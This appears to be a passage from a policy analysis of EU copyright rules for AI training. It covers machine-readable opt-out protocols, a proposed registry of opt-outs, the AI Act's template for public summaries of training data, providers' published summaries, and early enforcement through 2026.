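The photographer's robots.txt file has no effect on the blogs, because the crawler checks each blog's own file, and the bloggers may allow it in. The ban on crawling pirate sites won't help either, since an ordinary blog is not a persistent, commercial-scale infringer. Her metadata may still be in the reposted file, unless the blogging platform removed it. She could argue that the DSM Directive lets her reserve the use of a work wherever a copy appears, but the crawler has no way to detect that she has done so.

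An opt-out tied to a location, such as robots.txt, protects only the copies on that website. An opt-out attached to the file can stay with a picture when it is copied elsewhere, but anyone who handles the file can remove it.

### The search for agreed protocols

The EU's Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) published a study on generative AI and copyright in May 2025 that identified a range of technical opt-outs already in use. The Commission built on the study with a consultation from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*. The Commission wanted to compile a first list of protocols that signatories to the Code would have to follow in addition to robots.txt, and to review the list at least every two years.

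Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, told the Commission that its members had experience with several candidate opt-out methods. One was the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which lets a website reserve mining rights in machine-readable form and link to its licensing terms. Another, C2PA, attaches a record of origin to a file and can include an opt-out. Bitkom also named ai.txt, a counterpart to robots.txt for AI, and a "Do Not Train" registry run by the company Spawning.

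CEPIC, the European association of picture agencies, reports in its note *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and exposed strong disagreement. A workshop on 2 June 2026 did not resolve it. Boniface de Champris gives the technology industry's account in *Copyright & AI* (2026), written for the Disruptive Competition Project, a trade association's blog. He reports that the Commission postponed a second workshop because of the disagreement at the first. He also complains that it excluded technology trade associations, which left AI developers underrepresented.

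De Champris considers none of the seven protocols fit for purpose. He objects to TDMRep because French publishers developed it in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which never adopted it as a standard, and because he thinks robots.txt makes it redundant. He argues that metadata in files is easy to alter, is routinely stripped and doesn't reliably show who owns a work. He also argues that if the Commission made several such systems compulsory, developers would face higher costs and a fragmented web. He wants the Commission to leave the matter to bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains robots.txt.

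The point about TDMRep's origins is fair, though a presentation to the W3C (2025) lists major book publishers, academic publishers and newspapers among its users. The complaint about stripped metadata is weaker. If a website removes the mark, the crawler misses the opt-out, which harms the photographer, but that does not justify ignoring marks that survive. False marks are a more serious problem for developers, because a stranger could opt out a picture that he does not own.

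Rightsholders have their own objections to relying on robots.txt. AEPO-ARTIS objects that authors and performers often control neither the website nor the file. CEPIC argues that IPTC metadata has carried rights information with pictures for more than twenty years and should be recognised alongside location-based methods. AEPO-ARTIS also fears that an official list of opt-out methods could narrow the signatories' obligations, since they might stop looking for any others.

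The two sides do agree on the need for clarity. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, defends opt-outs over a system in which developers would need permission first. But it also calls for standardised, machine-readable reservations that leave as little doubt as possible about their validity. It estimates that the opt-out system preserves €942 billion of additional EU output by 2035 compared with a permission system, but it assumes that requiring permission would substantially slow AI development.

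An IETF working group has been trying to agree on a common vocabulary for telling AI developers how they may use content. This could let websites restrict later uses of a page, which robots.txt traditionally cannot do. The group missed its original target of August 2025, and Le Meur (2026) told the TDMRep community in March that discussions were still under way. Signatories have committed to follow future versions of robots.txt that the IETF shows to be workable, so an agreed extension could bind them without a new version of the Code.

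### A registry of opt-outs

None of these protocols reliably protects the copies on other people's blogs. In July 2026 the Commission published a study of a possible solution, an EU registry that would identify works by their content. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains how it would work. Software computes a fingerprint from the picture itself, using the International Standard Content Code, and the photographer registers the fingerprint with her opt-out. When a developer obtains a picture, it computes the fingerprint the same way and checks the registry for a match. The fingerprint can survive cropping, compression and a change of format, so it would also identify the bloggers' copies. The photographer could later change her opt-out by updating a single entry.

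The study found existing opt-outs "frequently fragmented" and often not effective enough (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*). It judged a registry feasible but recommended a pilot before any wider launch. The pilot would test a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*).

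Registration would have to remain optional. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not allow countries to make the enjoyment of copyright depend on formalities, and the Commission has said that a registry must not circumvent it. A developer therefore could not treat a missing entry as proof that a work was free to mine. The registry also would not decide who owns a work, so false claims would remain a problem. STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, a statement from the scientific publishers' association, adds that the system would be expensive and would not ensure that AI companies respect opt-outs. The objection about respecting opt-outs applies to every protocol the Commission is considering.

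The Commission has not yet decided whether to build the registry. In September 2026 it opened a broader copyright consultation, which included AI and ran until 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, complained in a submission, *Key Issues* (2026), that there was still no agreed standard and that developers did not respect even robots.txt. It asked for a standard and an EU registry. Until the EU-level discussions produce an agreement, the only protocols the Code requires signatories to obey are robots.txt and any that a recognised standards organisation has adopted.

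## The public summary of training data

A rightsholder who has opted out cannot tell from outside whether a developer has complied. Like Company faced this difficulty in its case against Google, in which Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that the company's articles had been used to train Gemini. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act addresses the problem by requiring every provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content.

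Developers used to disclose more about their training data voluntarily. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) reports that OpenAI published the exact composition of the training data for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, and attributes the new secrecy to competition. By mid-2024, Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) was describing training data as one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets".

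### Two readings of "sufficiently detailed"

Article 53 does not specify what the summary must be detailed enough to do. Under Recital 107, its purpose is to help copyright holders, and others with a legitimate interest, "to exercise and enforce their rights". Rightsholders conclude that the summary must let them find out whether a provider used their works, because they cannot enforce a right without knowing that someone may have infringed it.

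Developers rely on other parts of the same recital to argue that an overview of sources is enough. Under those parts, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. It could, for example, list the main datasets and describe the other sources in narrative form.

The examples favour the developers, since a novelist cannot tell from the name of a large dataset whether her book is in it. But an overview too general for any rightsholder to act on would defeat the recital's stated purpose. The AI Office had to decide how much detail to require. It received more than 430 responses to a consultation in the summer of 2024, and 111 stakeholders later commented on its plans. The European Commission published the resulting *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025.

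The Commission mostly chose to require an overview of the training data. Providers do not have to list individual works, because the Commission thinks this would go beyond a "summary". But they must list the websites from which they scraped the most content, a requirement that recital 107 does not mention.

### The three parts of the template

In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, states which languages the data covers and gives the latest date of collection. It also ticks a size range for each type of content. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. These ranges are so wide that Maynard, who compares published summaries, found GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters in the top range.

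The second part covers the sources of the data, and the amount of detail depends on the kind of source.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders or their representatives | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content (text, images, audio, video) |
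| Other private datasets, such as those from data brokers | The names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the collection period; the kinds of site; the domains that supplied the most content |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' interactions with its models or other services, and which services |
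| Synthetic data, meaning data that AI models generated | The names of the models on the market that produced it, and information about any others |

Providers must also describe anything else they used, such as books they digitised themselves.

The summary needs the least detail about licensed data. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about them. This is convincing for a newspaper that negotiated its own deal, but less so for a photographer whose agency licensed a million pictures at once. The category includes licences from collecting societies and content aggregators, whose members may not know which companies received their work.

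The third part covers how the provider processed the data. The provider must describe the measures it took to respect opt-outs, including the protocols it follows, and to remove illegal content. The template does not cover material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on it. A news publisher in Like Company's position would therefore learn nothing from the summary about articles that a chatbot only looks up for its answers.

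A provider must publish the summary on its website by the time it releases the model in the EU. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the summary. They may omit information that is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must justify the omission.

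### How the thresholds work

Suppose a large company has scraped 2 million domains. It must list the top 10% by the amount of content it took, which is 200,000 domains. A small or medium-sized firm must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. It would list 500 domains if it had scraped 10,000, and 1,000 if it had scraped 2 million, since 5% would be 100,000.

The ranking favours large sites. A few big news sites, forums and picture agencies can supply more text or images than thousands of personal pages, so the list might cover most of the scraped content but omit most of the people whose work was scraped. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of the rule also caused confusion. One difficulty is that video files are much bigger than text files, so a simple ranking by size would fill the list with video sites. The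 template says only that the selection should be representative across types of content.

A different threshold applies to public datasets. A provider must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that the provider used, so providers that use more public data can leave larger datasets unnamed. A company that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name a dataset of 250 billion tokens, roughly the text of two million novels, because its threshold would be 300 billion. A company that used only 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name the same dataset, because its threshold would be 150 billion.

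### What a photographer can find out

A photographer's site may be one of the 1.8 million domains that the large company does not have to list. She can still learn from a properly completed summary that the company trained on images, when it scraped the web and which crawlers it used. She can then block those crawlers and search her server's logs for earlier visits. A visit would show that the company had fetched her pages, though it may have discarded the pictures before training.

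If the company names a public image dataset, she can follow the link and look for her pictures there. This is probably her best chance of finding firm evidence, although the company may have used only part of the dataset.

If a website owner's domain is missing from the list in a company's public summary, her pictures may still have been used for training. The list includes only domains that the company scraped itself or had others scrape for it, so a site could supply a great deal of training data through a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl without being listed. The company may also have obtained her pictures from a blog that reposted them.

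The Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders who ask whether content from a particular domain was used in training, but providers are free to refuse. Even an honest answer about a rightsholder's own domain would not cover copies of their pictures on other people's blogs. The explanatory notice also refers to Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, under which a court can order the disclosure of information. That article applies only in infringement proceedings, so a rightsholder would need enough evidence to bring a case before using it to get more. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that the rightsholder still has to prove that the company used their work.

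### The objections and the trade-secret argument

Rightsholders' organisations responded within a week. In News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), dated 30 July, groups representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the claim that the template would give "sufficient" transparency about most works used in training. They complained that the Commission had largely ignored the people Article 53 was supposed to help, and asked it to revise both the template and the Code of Practice.

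Open Future had proposed its own design for the summary and was partly satisfied with the Commission's. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* notes that the Commission adopted the organisation's categories of data sources and its demand that summaries cover every stage of training. Open Future had also asked for exact figures on the size and composition of datasets, but the Commission settled for broad ranges.

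Developers argue that the choice of training data helps make one model better than another. Finding a good mixture takes many expensive experiments, which a rival could skip if it knew the mixture. The Commission accepted much of this argument and does not require providers to disclose the exact mixture of sources or how they select and filter data. Providers can also leave private datasets unnamed if their use is not publicly known. The Commission required more detail about public datasets because the information in them is already public.

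Providers have a strong trade-secret argument for withholding the proportions of their training data and the filters they used, but a weaker one for withholding domain names. Competitors crawl much the same web, and knowing that a company scraped a particular picture agency reveals little about how much weight it gave to the pictures. The agency could, however, use the disclosure to identify a company to sue. The Law Society of Ireland warns that mandatory disclosure may inadvertently create legal exposure for providers. This risk gives them a reason to be vague besides protecting trade secrets.

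### The summaries that providers published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They began with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller organisations: Hugging Face for SmolLM3-3B, the Swiss AI Initiative for its Apertus models, the open project SpeakLeash for Bielik, and Bria AI for Bria 3.2. They also assessed a document that Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model. It resembled the template, but Microsoft did not say it was the required summary.

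The researchers divided the template into 242 items, such as whether a provider gives its name and, separately, its contact details. An evaluator gave each item 1, 0.5 or 0 points, weighted by importance, and a second person checked the result. The transparency score reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score reflects whether people can easily find and understand it.

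Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. SmolLM3, Bielik and Bria scored between 82% and 88% for transparency and between 71% and 95% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Microsoft had responded to a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

These scores measure how well a provider completed the form, not how much a rightsholder can learn from it. Bria scored 95% for usefulness, but it had trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. People outside the companies also can't easily check the answers. In his review of AI training summaries, Maynard notes that no independent audit confirms, for example, that a provider which denies using crawled data is telling the truth.

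The largest developers were slow to publish summaries. In late 2025, some had published a few lines about training data in their general documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Google's lines for Gemini 3 Pro, which listed broad categories such as AI-generated synthetic data. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published summaries in March 2026, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission could begin enforcing the duty to publish one.

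The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group of Blankvoort and Pandit, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. All six developers that had published nothing in January had published at least one summary by then.

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
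| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |

Meta published summaries even though it had refused to sign the Code of Practice. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had also published summaries by December, after the lab found none from them in August. In a preliminary count, the lab still identified 46 models that it thought needed a summary but lacked one, including Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2. Some of these gaps may be lawful, because one summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each.

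### The missing domain names

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. This is the most serious defect in the summaries, since no other required information could point a website owner to her own site. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. Common Crawl publishes a new collection at regular intervals, so a rightsholder who knew the version could check it for her pages.

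OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) has the same gaps. In the template's section for domain names, OpenAI lists types of site instead, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The template offers only "yes" or "no" on whether the provider has licensed content from rightsholders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and wrote that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to archives. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, but names only its own crawler, GPTBot.

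OpenAI says in its summary that it takes steps to apply robots.txt opt-outs addressed to GPTBot to public web datasets as well as to its own crawling. This goes further than the Code of Practice, which does not commit signatories to check other people's datasets for opt-outs. A photographer who has blocked GPTBot could hold the company to that statement.

Anthropic's (2026) summary for Claude Opus 5 also begins its answer about domain names with kinds of content. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Common Crawl is the only individual dataset Anthropic describes, but finds Anthropic's description of its crawlers adequate.

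The Commission's explanatory notice would give providers only a weak defence of such answers. It refers to a summary of the top domain names "in a summarised narrative form", but in the template the Commission tells providers to list the domains, gives "example.com" as a model and suggests a downloadable file. The Commission also told Parliament in 2026 that summaries should include a list of the top 10% of scraped domains.

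Even a complete list would help only some rightsholders. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a paper by researchers mostly at Stanford University, compares data disclosure to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. The template illustrates the problem because it organises information by the provider's sources, whereas a rightsholder starts with a particular work and wants to know where it was used.

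### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly and order corrections. As with the copyright policy, however, it does not assess individual works. It can act if a provider omits its domain list, because the omission is visible in the form.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. Some of the Commission's questions that week concerned security. It also asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said these requests went to developers that had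 not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them.

That choice of targets leaves out a company that answered the informal questions and published a vague summary. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for failing to reply. The Commission can also order changes or, as a last resort, fine a provider for breaching the copyright duties themselves. No fine under either duty had become public by early December 2026.

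Rightsholders can try to influence what the Office investigates through its new complaint tool, which is open to any person or company, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A separate channel lets companies that build products on a model complain about matters including the provider's copyright policy. A photographer could therefore use the complaint tool to report a missing domain list, but not to obtain a ruling on her own pictures.

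The Commission is still working out its procedures. Draft rules described in Rijo (2026), *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, would give it five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. A provider under investigation could see the case file only through outside advisers.

### Parliament's demands and the review of the 2019 directive

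In a resolution of 10 March 2026, before enforcement began, the European Parliament called for greater transparency about the use of protected works, measures to make voluntary licensing easier, and fair remuneration for rightsholders. It also singled out news publishers, which have trouble controlling how AI companies use their articles. The resolution, which does not change the law, followed Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, for which the German conservative Axel Voss was responsible.

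In its reply, the Commission called the template a "clear and uniform framework" that gives rightsholders insight into training data. But it also promised to consider other ways for them to get the information they need to license their works and enforce their rights. That promise is hard to reconcile with the view that the template already does enough. The Commission said it would look into new measures to help the parties agree licences at a price that reflects the works' market value, and to strengthen rightsholders' position in disputes over training. It did not commit to compulsory payment or a list of works.

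Those questions are now part of the review of the DSM Directive. In May 2026 the Commission asked for views on whether rightsholders have adequate access to information about training data and whether the EU should do more to support licensing, as MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reported. A broader consultation followed and closed on 3 November. The Commission may propose targeted legislation in early 2027.
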